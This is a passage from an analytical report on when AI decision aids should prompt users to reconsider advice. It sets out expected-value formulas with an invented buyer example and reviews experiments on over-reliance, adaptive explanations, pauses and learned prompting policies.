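| Both required | L and r both reach those levels | Misses the moderate buyer | $43 |
| Either sufficient | L or r reaches its level | Prompts the sceptical buyer and on the small order | $37 |
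| Falling trust threshold | r exceeds 0.3 + $67/L | None | $56 |

Prompting when either signal is high catches both cases where a prompt is useful, but it has the lowest total value, mostly because it interrupts the sceptical buyer on a large order. That mistake costs $17, while the needless prompt on the small order takes little more than a minute of the buyer's time. The ranking would change if the cases were not equally common. For example, a firm with many moderate buyers would lose more by requiring both signals.

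The falling threshold comes from solving the formula for r:

r > (1 − p) × u / (p × d) + c / (p × d × L).

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.6 when a mistake costs $222, 0.37 when it costs $1,000 and 0.31 when it costs $5,000, and it never falls below 0.3. A designer who let it fall to zero for the most important orders would prompt the sceptical buyer when prompting does the most damage.

The falling threshold is correct in every case here because the same formula produced both the rule and the values. In practice, it would need good estimates. If the prompt prevented 20% of errors instead of 30%, prompting the moderate buyer on a large order would lose $7 on average instead of gaining $13.

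The same buyer's r can also vary. According to the model in *When Thinking Pays Off*, people have less reason to defer to an AI as the stakes rise, so r might fall as L grows. However, Johnson's participants over-relied more when the stakes were raised. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reanalysed data from a study of forensic decisions and argue that over-reliance may arise case by case rather than from a stable tendency of the person. A buyer's record on small orders may therefore be a poor predictor of what she will do with a large one.

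### When the AI is better than its user

In all four cases, the aid was wrong 10% of the time. Suppose the firm replaces it with one that is wrong 1% of the time, and a buyer who knows this accepts 90% of its wrong advice. All five rules would prompt her on a large order, at least if the designer forgot to update the falling threshold. Without prompts, she would accept wrong advice nine times in 1,000 such orders. The prompts would prevent about three of those errors and cause about ten new ones. She trusts the aid because it is good, and interrupting her makes her decisions worse. A prompt could be worth showing her on a large order only if it almost never led her to reject right advice.

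The p in the formula must be the chance that this particular piece of advice is wrong, which can differ greatly from the AI's overall error rate. Suppose one patient in 100 has a disease, and an aid correctly classifies 90% of patients who have the disease and 90% of those who don't. Only about 8% of its positive diagnoses are right, for the same reason that most of the over-reliance detector's alarms were false. Mikhaylova and colleagues think people over-rely partly because they mistake the AI's reliability for the chance that a given answer is correct. They argue that a more accurate AI could therefore make over-reliance worse.

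Some researchers compare the AI's chance of being right directly with the user's. To see how this fits the model, imagine a user who would otherwise always follow the AI, and a prompt that makes her always use her own judgment. The prompt helps when she is right and the AI is wrong, and does harm when the reverse is true. Cases where both are right or both are wrong cancel out, so the bracket in the formula becomes her accuracy minus the AI's, and she should be prompted when

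L × (P_H − P_AI) > c.

*When Thinking Pays Off* uses this condition to describe when a user would choose to work through the case herself, where c is her effort. If she knew both probabilities and cared about the loss as much as the firm does, she would stop to think without a prompt. The system can help when it has better estimates than she does, or when someone else would bear the loss.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) built such a rule in *Who Should I Trust*. Earlier designs had encouraged people to doubt the AI whenever its confidence fell below a cut-off. Ma and colleagues objected that even when the AI's confidence is low, it may be more likely to be right than the user. They couldn't rely on users' stated confidence, because in a small study it was unrelated to their accuracy.

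Their participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts such as age and occupation. Each participant first judged 20 people without help. The software turned these judgments into if-then rules, which the participant could correct. For each new person, it found the ten most similar people whose incomes were known and checked whether the participant's rules would have been right about them. The estimate of the participant's accuracy was the average, over those ten, of

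w × a + (1 − w) × 0.5.

Here a is 1 if the rules gave the right answer and 0 if they didn't. w is 2/(2 + distance), where the distance measures how different the two people are. A right answer about an identical person counts as 1. At a distance of 2 it counts as 0.75, and as the distance grows its value approaches 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

In a test with 30 participants, Ma and colleagues looked at the cases where only the participant or only the AI was right. The comparison of estimated accuracies correctly identified which one was right in 76% of these cases, and a cut-off on the AI's confidence did so in 67%.

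A later experiment with 289 people compared several designs, using an AI that was right 70% of the time. In the adaptive design, participants had to answer before seeing the advice only when the software estimated that they were more likely than the AI to be right. Otherwise, they saw the advice immediately. These participants were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for people who always saw the advice with the AI's confidence and 72.1% for people without AI. They agreed with wrong advice less often than people who saw the AI's confidence, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with right advice. No group had to answer first every time, so the improvement may have come from answering first rather than from the software choosing when to require it.

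The adaptive design also uses anchoring on purpose. When the AI seemed more likely to be right, its answer was shown first, which was meant to pull people towards it. One participant described having "more or less yielded" when this happened. If the estimate of the AI's accuracy is wrong, the design can pull the user towards a wrong answer.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) used a similar comparison to decide whether to show advice at all. In their experiment, 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 criminal defendants, estimating the risk that each defendant would violate the terms of their release before trial. After the participant's first estimate, a policy learned from earlier participants' data showed the algorithm's estimate only if it predicted that the algorithm's was likely to be better. Estimates were scored from 0 to 1, with larger errors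 penalised more heavily.

| When participants saw the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the policy predicted it would be better | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was better | 0.825 |

The learned policy beat constant advice by a small margin. The last row shows how much a better policy could add, but it requires knowing the outcome in advance. Participants given advice at random intervals followed it more often when they received it less often, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect". Users might similarly heed warnings less if they see them too often, but this experiment tested only advice.

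Comparing accuracy alone ignores the stakes. If every estimate above 30% counts as high-risk, participants with the learned policy wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke them, compared with 42%. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so the learned policy avoided about ten false alarms and added about three misses per 100 defendants. A court that considered a miss more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would have preferred constant advice.

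Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tried a simpler version with a language model. Participants first took a five-question quiz on each of four topics. On any topic where they had scored higher than the model, they needed an extra click to see its answer, and the screen reminded them of both scores. (The paper's formula has the inequality reversed, but the text is clear.) Participants asked for the model's answers less often, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. They also asked less often in biology, where nobody had scored well enough to need the extra click. A rule that calculates the value of each prompt separately would leave out this effect on other decisions.

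Five questions are also too few to tell whether the user or the model is more accurate. A user who gets 60% of questions right in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four out of five right. She would then appear more accurate than a model that is right 70% of the time, and the system would discourage her from using the model.

### Horvitz on when software should interrupt

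Weighing the expected benefit of an interruption against its cost is an old idea in interface design. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to open his calendar when a message seemed to be about a meeting. LookOut estimated the probability that he wanted the calendar. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether he wanted it and whether the program opened it. If B is the benefit of opening a wanted calendar and H the harm of opening an unwanted one, each compared with doing nothing, the program should act when the probability is greater than

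H / (H + B).

If B is 4 and H is 1, the threshold is 20%. If the user is concentrating on something else, so that H rises to 6, the threshold rises to 60%. If he is in a hurry and would suffer more from opening the calendar himself, B rises and the threshold falls.

The prompting rule works the same way, but it uses the probability that the user is about to accept wrong advice instead of the probability that the user wants the calendar. That probability is p × r, which is 6% for the trusting buyer and 2% for the sceptical one. On a large order the threshold is about 3%, so the rule prompts only the trusting buyer. If the order were a thousand times larger, the threshold would still be about 3%, because B and H would grow together. LookOut didn't have this problem, because an unwanted calendar is only a nuisance however important the meeting is.

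Horvitz also considered having the program ask the user what he wanted. Asking is less annoying than opening an unwanted calendar but less convenient than opening a wanted one, so there are two thresholds. The program does nothing when the user is unlikely to want the calendar, asks when the probability is moderate, and opens it when the probability is high. Designers or users could set these thresholds directly, without assigning a value to each outcome. Someone who finds it hard to put a number on the harm of a misdiagnosis may still be able to say how many needless prompts she would tolerate to catch one.

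The cost of interruption, c, also varies from moment to moment. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) estimates it by averaging over what the user might be doing, based on evidence such as her calendar, typing and the sound in her office. If there is a 70% chance that the buyer is doing routine work, when a prompt would cost $1, and a 30% chance that she is concentrating, when it would cost $6, the expected cost is $2.50. The cost also varies from person to person. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes a survey in which some phone users didn't mind interruptions at work while others found them very disruptive, so the researchers who ran it recommended personalised models.

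Horvitz and colleagues also suggest postponing alerts or combining several into one. The buyer could review five orders together at the end of the afternoon, provided they haven't gone out yet. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assigns separate penalties to interrupting a person and to the time she takes to answer, and adds another for each period that a task remains unfinished. Combining prompts means fewer interruptions, but it delays the earlier orders and may save little thinking time.

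In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out that Horvitz's model deals with single decisions, whereas an AI agent may carry out dozens of linked steps. If the agent picks the wrong date in step 3 of a travel booking, it may have to redo the hotel, flight and taxi bookings. The loss therefore depends on how much later work builds on the mistake, so a check can be worthwhile even at a step that looks trivial. Zhou and colleagues modelled the time needed to confirm, diagnose, correct and redo work, and used this to place checks during a task. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

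### When information is missing

A new user has no record. Srinivasan and Thomason had no trust rating from before the first problem in their experiments, so they left that problem out of their analysis of trust and reliance. A working system still needs a rule for whether to prompt on the first decision.

For new buyers with no trust rating, the formula suggests using the average r. Treating the missing rating as low trust would mean never prompting them, and treating it as high trust would mean always prompting them on large orders. If half of new buyers have an r of 0.6 and half have 0.2, the average is 0.4, and the system should prompt a new buyer when a mistake would cost more than about $667. If buyers are more likely to accept advice on orders where it tends to be wrong, for instance because the aid's mistakes are especially convincing, the average underestimates the danger.

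Measuring new buyers' trust may be worthwhile. On a large order, prompting every new buyer gains $13 on average. Prompting only the trusting ones would gain $21.50 per order, so knowing which buyers are trusting is worth up to $8.50. That is far more than the 17 cents of working time a five-second trust rating would take, though a rating gives only a rough idea of r.

Missing estimates of the stakes need different treatment, because being unable to estimate a loss is no reason to assume it is small. For example, a rule that treated unrated conversations with Claude as low-stakes might never prompt someone who asked about chest pain. The designer could use the average loss for similar questions, or have the system ask what the answer is for.

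### A limit on prompts per session

A user may not tolerate 20 prompts in an afternoon, even if each is worthwhile by itself, so a designer can limit the number. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on the clarifying questions that AI agents ask in customer service. The study used eight language models and simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. A limit of one to three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the task reward they received without a limit.

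Their measure of attention counts 1 unit per question, plus up to 1 more if the question is hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking. Averaged over the three limits, the task reward fell from 49.4 to 44.7 and attention use fell from 29.5 to 13.7, both on scales from 0 to 100. A user would prefer the limited agent if she were willing to give up more than about 0.3 points of reward to save one point of attention. Clarifying questions collect facts that the agent lacks, so the size of this trade-off may differ for prompts that make people think again.

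If prompts are limited, the system must also choose when to use them. Suppose the firm allows one prompt per session, and an order where a prompt is worth $13 arrives before one where it is worth $43. A rule that prompts whenever the value is positive would use the only prompt on the first order and gain $30 less than if it had waited. The system could instead require a value of at least $20 early in the session and lower that threshold near the end if the prompt is still unused. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations that the company's policy required, and a hospital would similarly need to exempt warnings about drug combinations that nobody should take.

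### Choosing a stronger prompt

A system with several prompts can choose the one with the highest expected value, and show nothing if every value is negative. For each prompt, it calculates

L × (p × r × d − (1 − p) × u) − c

with that prompt's own d, u and c. Suppose the firm has three prompts, again with invented numbers, and p is still 0.1. For the trusting buyer, whose r is 0.6, the best choice depends on the stakes:

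| Prompt | d | u | c | Best when a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | Less than $119 |
| Short question | 0.1 | 0.002 | $0.50 | $119 to $313 |
| One-minute pause | 0.3 | 0.01 | $2 | $313 to $500 |
| Four-minute discussion | 0.5 | 0.01 | $8 | More than $500 |

For the sceptical buyer, the pause is never worthwhile, as before. But the short question is the best choice once a mistake would cost more than $2,500, and the discussion once it would cost more than about $9,400. The finding that no stakes justify a prompt therefore applies to a particular prompt and user. When both kinds of error are equally costly, a prompt can be worthwhile at some level of stakes only if

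r × d / u > (1 − p) / p.

The right-hand side is 9 when the aid is wrong 10% of the time and 99 when it is wrong 1% of the time. As AI advice improves, a prompt must become much better at stopping wrong acceptances without causing wrong rejections. A longer wait might raise d, but it could raise u just as much. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to both suppliers' delivery records might therefore help the buyer more than another minute of waiting, because she could check the recommendation without redoing the whole comparison.

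## Trials that compare adaptive with uniform prompting

The buyers in the invented firm behave exactly as the formula assumes, but real users may not. To test whether choosing when to prompt is worth the trouble, researchers need to randomly assign people to at least three groups: one that never gets the prompt, one that gets it on every decision (uniform), and one that gets it only when the trigger rule fires (adaptive). Only a comparison between the adaptive and uniform groups can show that the trigger rule adds anything. If the adaptive group does better than the group without prompts, the prompts help, but a prompt that helped on every decision would produce the same result.

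### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason ran five experiments on adaptive assistance, using the same 30-problem sessions they used in their work on trust and reliance. Participants answered each problem alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision. In the adaptive groups, the 0-to-10 trust rating they gave after each problem determined what they saw on the next one.

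Each group had either 30 laypeople, who chose between two answers to a science question, or 20 doctors, who chose among four diagnoses. The first four experiments used a simulated AI. For each problem, a program drew a confidence level between 50% and 95%, then gave the right answer with that probability. Some laypeople had an overconfident version, which was right less often than its displayed confidence implied. Laypeople were right 67% of the time without help, while the standard AI was right 71% of the time and the overconfident one 64%. Doctors were right 74% of the time without help.

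| What participants saw | When, in the adaptive group | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the AI's answer | Trust below 5 | Never, always |
| Reasons against the AI's answer | Trust above 8 | Never, always |
| Both kinds of explanation | For it below 5, against it above 8 | Never |
| A ten-second pause | Before the advice below 5, after it above 8 | Never |
| Both kinds, from a language model | For it below 5, against it above 8 | Never |

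Only the experiments in the first two rows had a group that was "always" shown explanations. Even that group saw one only when the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, so the prompting wasn't quite uniform.

The supporting explanations gave three or four sentences of reasons for the AI's answer. Srinivasan and Thomason expected them to help distrustful users, since doctors had rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. Participants had to wait 15 seconds after seeing the advice before they could enter a final decision, so the explanations were combined with a forced delay.

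When trust was low, under-reliance was 13–31% lower and accuracy 10–19% higher in the adaptive group than in the group without explanations, across all three settings (laypeople with each of the two versions of the AI, and doctors). Total inappropriate reliance (the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate) was 9–38% lower. It is unclear from the wording whether these figures are percentage points or proportions of the original rate.

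Participants who always saw the explanations did not improve in the same way. Doctors made less accurate decisions than with no explanations. Among laypeople with the standard AI, constant explanations increased under-reliance when trust was low, which is the error they were supposed to prevent. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these participants saw so many misleading explanations that they stopped trusting them. This is plausible because, if the laypeople and the standard AI made their mistakes independently, the AI would have been wrong in about 45% of their disagreements, and the explanations in those cases would have supported the wrong answer.

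However, a simpler reason for the poor results is that supporting explanations encourage people to accept the advice, and earlier research had found that they cause over-reliance. The group that always saw these explanations got this encouragement even when their trust was already at nine or ten. The experiment is therefore good evidence against arguing for the AI's answer to people who already believe it, but weaker evidence against uniform prompts that try to make people more careful.

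### Counter-explanations at high trust

The experiment with counter-explanations is closer to the doctor's problem. The AI recommended an answer and gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. In one case, it diagnosed acute laryngitis in a seven-year-old boy with a fever and a hoarse voice. Its counter-explanation was that the pain in his right tonsil and under his jaw might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis, which was a reasonable objection even though the diagnosis was right.

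On balance, the counter-explanations seem to have helped. When trust was above 8, over-reliance was 10–23% lower in the adaptive group than in the group without explanations, total inappropriate reliance was 19–36% lower, and accuracy was 8–20% higher. The figures in the paper's abstract, up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% higher accuracy, are the best results from two different experiments, the first with supporting explanations and the second with counter-explanations.

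The benefits were smaller for participants who saw a counter-explanation at every disagreement. Among laypeople using the overconfident AI, these participants did worse at high trust than those who saw no counter-explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may read counter-explanations less closely when one appears every time. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how closely people read.

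This is the best evidence here that adaptive prompts beat nearly uniform ones, but the researchers' significance tests compare the adaptive group with the group that saw no explanations, not with the group that always saw them. With 20 or 30 people in each group, some of the difference between the adaptive group and the group that always saw explanations could be chance.

Ibanez's student thesis tested another kind of adaptation. It compared adaptive with non-adaptive explanations for 40 people supervising robots and found no significant difference. A study of that size could easily miss a moderate improvement, so the result doesn't contradict the larger experiments.

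### Using both explanations, and a real language model

A system can argue for its answer when a user's trust is low and against it when the same user's trust is high. When Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with laypeople and doctors, the benefits of the two kinds of explanation added together. No group saw the arguments both for and against the answer every time, so that uniform approach could have worked just as well.

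They then repeated the experiment with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the science questions. The model worked through each question ten times. Its most frequent answer became the advice, and the share of runs that reached this answer became its confidence. When their trust was low, participants saw the reasoning from a run that agreed with the advice, and when it was high, they saw the reasoning from a run that disagreed. Each group had 30 people.

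| | No explanations | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Under-reliance, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Total inappropriate reliance, trust below 5 or above 8 | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The 83.5% total is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, so the scale runs to 200%. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100%, because their over-reliance rate is 100% and their under-reliance rate is zero. Someone who rejects all advice also scores 100%, as does someone who tosses a coin, on average. A total below 100% means that people accept right advice more often than wrong advice, and the distance below 100% is the gap between the two acceptance rates. That gap was 16.5 percentage points without explanations and 31.8 with them, so participants became almost twice as good at telling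 right advice from wrong, though they still weren't very good at it.

Adding the two rates also gives them equal weight, however often the AI is right. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, and a prompt lowers over-reliance by 20 percentage points but raises under-reliance by ten. The prompt prevents four errors among the 20 pieces of wrong advice and causes eight among the 80 pieces of right advice, so users make four more errors even though the sum of the two rates falls by ten points. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest weighting the two kinds of error, because they may differ in importance. For example, a company that sells an aid to doctors may worry more about over-reliance because it could be liable for the results.

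The system could show a counter-explanation only if at least one of the language model's ten runs had reached the other answer. When all ten runs agreed, it showed none, even if the participant's trust was at ten. The trigger thus depended on the model's uncertainty as well as the user's trust. This probably spared participants some needless objections to right answers. But the system also gave no warning when all ten runs gave the same wrong answer, and a participant who trusted the model highly would have had little reason to doubt a confidence of 100%.

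### The ten-second pause

Explanations interrupt people but also give them new information. To test interruption alone, Srinivasan and Thomason gave laypeople a pause with no explanation. When trust was low, the screen showed a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking, and then the advice appeared. When trust was high, the advice appeared immediately with a request to consider it carefully, and participants had to wait ten seconds before they could enter a final decision.

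The low-trust pause had little effect. The high-trust pause reduced total inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy, compared with no pause.

The experiment provides evidence that a pause at high trust is better than none, but not that an adaptive pause is better than a uniform one, because no group paused on every decision. The results at high trust would look the same if pausing helped equally at every level of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that cognitive forcing is "particularly useful" for reducing over-reliance when trust is high, but to support that comparison they would have needed to test the same pause at other levels of trust. The pause they used at low trust came before the advice and was meant to prevent a different error.

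An adaptive pause could still be the better choice if it only matched a uniform one, because it would take less time. If a participant's trust was above 8 for a quarter of her decisions, the adaptive pause would add 75 seconds over 30 problems, compared with five minutes for a uniform pause.

### What else could explain the improvements

The 15-second wait makes it hard to tell why the supporting explanations worked. Participants who saw an explanation had both more information and more time than those who didn't. The pause used when trust was low was ineffective, which suggests that the information mattered more, but that pause came before the advice, when participants had nothing to check yet. A group that waited 15 seconds after seeing the advice, with no explanation, would have separated the effect of time from the effect of information.

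Every participant, including those in the comparison groups, had also met two deliberation prompts before the experiment's own prompt appeared. They had to answer before seeing the advice, and the buttons for that answer stayed inactive for ten seconds so that people would read the question. The 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues tested both designs as cognitive forcing functions, though its wait was longer and delayed the advice. The results therefore show what an explanation or a pause adds for people who have already had to wait and commit to an answer. With an ordinary aid that displays "dengue" as soon as the doctor opens it, a prompt might have more room to improve decisions, or users might ignore it.

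The comparisons at high trust have a more serious weakness, because the intervention can change who reports high trust. Suppose each group has ten participants who would normally rate their trust at nine. Five are patient and accept 20% of wrong advice, and five are hasty and accept 60%. Without a pause, over-reliance at high trust is 40%. In the group with the pause, the hasty participants learn that a rating of nine brings a ten-second wait, so they start reporting eight. Over-reliance at high trust then falls to 20% because only the patient participants still report high trust, even though nobody's decisions have changed.

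Comparing all the disagreements in each group avoids this problem, because people were assigned to groups at random. In that comparison, the adaptive supporting explanations still improved results in all three settings, and the adaptive counter-explanations did so in almost all cases, though by less than at high trust. These smaller improvements are more trustworthy than the headline figures. For the language model, the published table covers only moments of low or high trust, so the fall in over-reliance from 56.4% to 42.4% may still be affected by the problem.

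The 14-point fall in over-reliance also rests on few decisions. In each group, 30 people solved 30 problems. If the model was about as accurate as the simulated AI, it would have wrongly contradicted a correct first answer about 175 times per group. Even if every decision were independent, each group would need almost 100 such cases at high trust (nine or ten) for a 14-point difference to reach conventional significance. Unless participants reported high trust more than half of the time, this difference alone could be due to chance. The other three figures in the table also moved in the right direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

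The decisions aren't independent, because each person made many of them, and people whose trust is usually high contribute most of the high-trust moments. To check whether this affected the results, Srinivasan and Thomason calculated each person's rates and then averaged them across people who had at least three relevant decisions. The overall trends were similar. But at low or high trust, most groups had fewer than ten people left for measuring over-reliance or under-reliance, and fewer than five for the total. The detailed results at high trust may therefore come from only a handful of people.

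### Trust ratings and immediate feedback

The trigger in these experiments was a trust rating that participants gave 30 times. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that asking people about trust changes how much they depend on an AI. Srinivasan and Thomason compared laypeople who rated their trust with others who didn't, and the ratings don't seem to have made much difference. Over-reliance was 34.8% with ratings and 37.2% without, under-reliance was 40.7% and 42.0%, and accuracy was 61.9% and 60.2%. The comparison didn't cover people whose ratings triggered an intervention.

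Participants saw the correct answer after every problem, which is rare outside a laboratory. This feedback affects users' trust, and therefore when the rule prompts them. In the experiment, a participant who rated her trust at nine and then saw the AI make two mistakes would probably lower her rating, and the counter-explanations would stop. A doctor who never learns how her cases turned out might keep her rating at nine for months. A rule that prompts users who rate their trust above eight would then prompt her on every decision, which is in effect the uniform design that did worse in the experiments. To prevent this, a designer would need outcomes from at least some cases, or a limit on the number of prompts.

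The participants also had little at stake. They earned ten cents for each right answer, whether the question was about salt dissolving in water or a child who couldn't speak properly. The doctors were real but their patients were synthetic, and a doctor may treat an objection differently when ignoring it could injure someone.

### Withholding advice from people who over-rely

Swaroop and colleagues adapted to the person instead of the moment. After using probe questions to identify over-reliers in one experiment, they ran a second, larger one with the same task of choosing medicines for sick aliens. They recruited 652 people and excluded 112 who failed the practice questions and 14 who answered too quickly or slowly, leaving 526.

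For the first six minutes or so, participants saw a random mix of three kinds of assistance. Sometimes the AI's recommendation appeared immediately, sometimes it appeared only after they had answered, and sometimes they had no AI. Two of the early questions were probes. The software used the answers to classify each participant as an over-relier or not, and then switched to one of four policies. The personalised policy chose the assistance like this:

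| The AI's advice | Question | Over-reliers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certain" | Easy | Advice immediately | Answer first, then advice |
| "Certain" | Hard | Advice immediately | Advice immediately |
| "Uncertain" | Easy | No advice | Advice immediately |
| "Uncertain" | Hard | No advice | Advice immediately |

The only deliberation prompt in this table is asking people to answer first. The policy uses it only on easy questions, and only with people who don't over-rely. It either shows over-reliers the advice or hides it, and never asks them to stop and think.

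A second group got the maladaptive policy, which swapped the table's two columns, so over-reliers saw what the table lists for everyone else, and vice versa. A third group always saw the advice immediately, and a fourth continued with the random mix. No group had to answer first on every question, so this experiment, like the one with the pause, lacks a uniform prompt for comparison.

Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for an acceptable but inferior one and 0 for a wrong one. The results below show how far their average score was above or below the AI's, and their average time per question.

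| Policy | Over-reliers: score | Over-reliers: time | Everyone else: score | Everyone else: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +0.03 | 32.5 s | +0.05 | 50.6 s |
| Maladaptive | −0.03 | 37.5 s | +0.08 | 39.8 s |
| Advice immediately | −0.03 | 31.0 s | +0.09 | 43.5 s |
| Random | −0.10 | 39.1 s | +0.09 | 48.6 s |

Over-reliers did significantly better with the personalised policy than with any of the others (p = 0.006 against both the maladaptive policy and immediate advice, and p = 0.001 against the random mix). The differences in score were not significant for everyone else, or for all participants together, who scored 0.04 above the AI with either the personalised policy or immediate advice.

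### An AI that knows when it is wrong

The improvement for over-reliers depends on how "uncertain" is defined. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues counted the AI as uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong, and as certain whenever it was the best medicine or an acceptable one. The second experiment used the same policy, and their analysis still treats uncertain and wrong advice as the same. Over-reliers therefore saw no more wrong recommendations after the personalised policy began.

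For over-reliers, the personalised policy matched immediate advice when the recommendation was right or acceptable, and hid the recommendation when it was wrong. The 0.06 difference in score therefore shows how much over-reliers gained from not seeing wrong advice. This is a useful measure of the harm wrong advice does, but no deployed system could get this result, because a system that could identify its wrong recommendations could avoid making them. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model may not estimate its uncertainty this well.

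A real signal would make mistakes in both directions. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its uncertainty signal flags 70% of these but also 20% of the other 800. A policy that hid the flagged advice would hide 140 wrong recommendations and 160 useful ones. The results from the random mix suggest that this could be expensive. It hid the advice on about a third of questions, whether right or wrong, and over-reliers scored 0.07 lower than when they always saw the advice immediately. (The random mix also made them answer first on another third, so hiding useful advice may not be the only reason.)

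The experiment also gives little support to identifying over-reliers. The maladaptive policy gave everyone else the treatment meant for over-reliers, which hid wrong advice. These people scored slightly higher than under the policy meant for them (0.08 against 0.05, not a significant difference) and took almost 11 seconds less per question (a significant difference). Because participants were assigned to the policies at random, one can combine the two groups who had wrong advice hidden to estimate the effect of hiding it from everybody. The paper's statistics imply that the comparison included 226 over-reliers and 272 other people. With those proportions, hiding wrong advice from everybody would have given an average score of about 0.06 above the AI in 36 seconds per question, compared with 0.04 in 42 seconds under the personalised policy.

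The best policy in these data therefore depends only on whether the AI is wrong, not on whether the user over-relies on it. With a realistic uncertainty signal, knowing whether a user over-relies might become useful, because hiding a recommendation flagged as uncertain would help an over-relier more than someone who can check it. Testing this would require an experiment in which the AI is sometimes confidently wrong.

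### How the policy changed careful users

Participants not classed as over-reliers took longer with the personalised policy than with immediate advice, and much longer than with the maladaptive policy. This surprised Swaroop and colleagues, who had found no such difference in their first experiment. To explain it, they examined how often these participants followed wrong advice and merely acceptable advice.

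In the first experiment, everyone spent ten minutes with the random mix before the policies began. The people who didn't over-rely seem to have learned to check the AI's recommendation against the rules and accept it if it passed. Afterwards, they followed only 22% of wrong recommendations under every policy. They followed 57–60% of acceptable ones, because a medicine can pass the check without being the best available.

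In the second experiment, the personalised policy began after about six minutes. The supposedly careful participants under this policy then followed 41% of the wrong recommendations they saw, compared with 18% for similar participants who continued with the random mix. Some participants checked the advice, some followed it without checking, and some ignored it and worked everything out themselves, which took longest.

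When the advice was wrong, the personalised policy always showed it to this group immediately, whereas the random mix sometimes made them answer first. That could account for part of the difference. But in the first experiment, immediate advice did not have this effect on people who had already learned to check. The timing of the switch therefore seems to matter, though the researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, and the two experiments classified people differently.

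If this interpretation is right, an adaptive system can make its own measurements out of date. The software classified these people as careful at six minutes and gave them the assistance that suits careful people. Some of them then became less careful, but the software never tested them again. A hospital would be relying on the same kind of early measurement if it used two probe questions in a doctor's first week to decide how to show her advice for the next year.

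Participants' opinions of the AI followed the same pattern. This group rated the AI's helpfulness on a five-point scale, averaging 0.73 under the maladaptive policy and −0.03 under the personalised one. They preferred the policy that never showed them wrong advice, although the researchers had designed it for other people. The over-reliers reported putting less effort into the task in both experiments. Some of them may have just wanted to finish a 20-minute online study, so a result about them may not apply to a doctor who over-relies because she is tired or believes the aid.

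### Stakes and over-reliance in the same rule

None of these experiments used both the stakes and signs of over-reliance to decide when to prompt the user. Srinivasan and Thomason paid the same ten cents for every right answer, and Swaroop and colleagues scored every alien on the same scale. Because the stakes were constant in both experiments, a trust threshold that falls as the stakes rise would never have changed. The earlier trials by Ma and colleagues and by Noti and Chen also left out the stakes.

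Designers can't safely fill this gap by combining results from separate experiments. Johnson's participants over-relied more when he raised the stakes, but their ratings of the task's importance stayed the same. If trust ratings were equally unresponsive, a doctor could rate her trust at seven both when deciding carefully about a sore throat and when deciding carelessly about suspected meningitis. A threshold of eight, which worked for science questions at ten cents each, would then give her no prompt in the meningitis case, where it could help most. Or she might already be checking every detail of that case, and a prompt would only give her a reason to doubt a correct diagnosis.

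## Learning the rule from data

The formula for the invented firm works only if the designer has good estimates. Instead of setting thresholds by hand, the designer can have the software try different kinds of help, record which decisions turn out right, and work out the rule from the results.

### Choosing by trial and error

A gambler in front of several slot machines can find out which one pays best only by playing them all, and every coin spent on a poor machine is wasted. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit". In a contextual bandit, the best machine also depends on something the gambler can observe, such as the time of day. For an AI aid, the machines are the forms of support it could offer, and the context is the case in front of the user. Each decision goes through the same cycle:

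1. The software records the features of the case.
2. It chooses a form of support.
3. The user decides, and the software receives the correct answer.
4. It updates its estimate of how often she is wrong with that support on similar cases.

The software cannot observe what a user would have decided with different support. If it always chose the form of support with the best results so far, a few unlucky results could permanently rule out a useful prompt, so it has to try the alternatives occasionally.

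*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that learns a separate rule for each user in this way. Noti and Chen had learned one rule from earlier participants and applied it to everyone. Modiste starts with no information about the user and keeps learning as she works.

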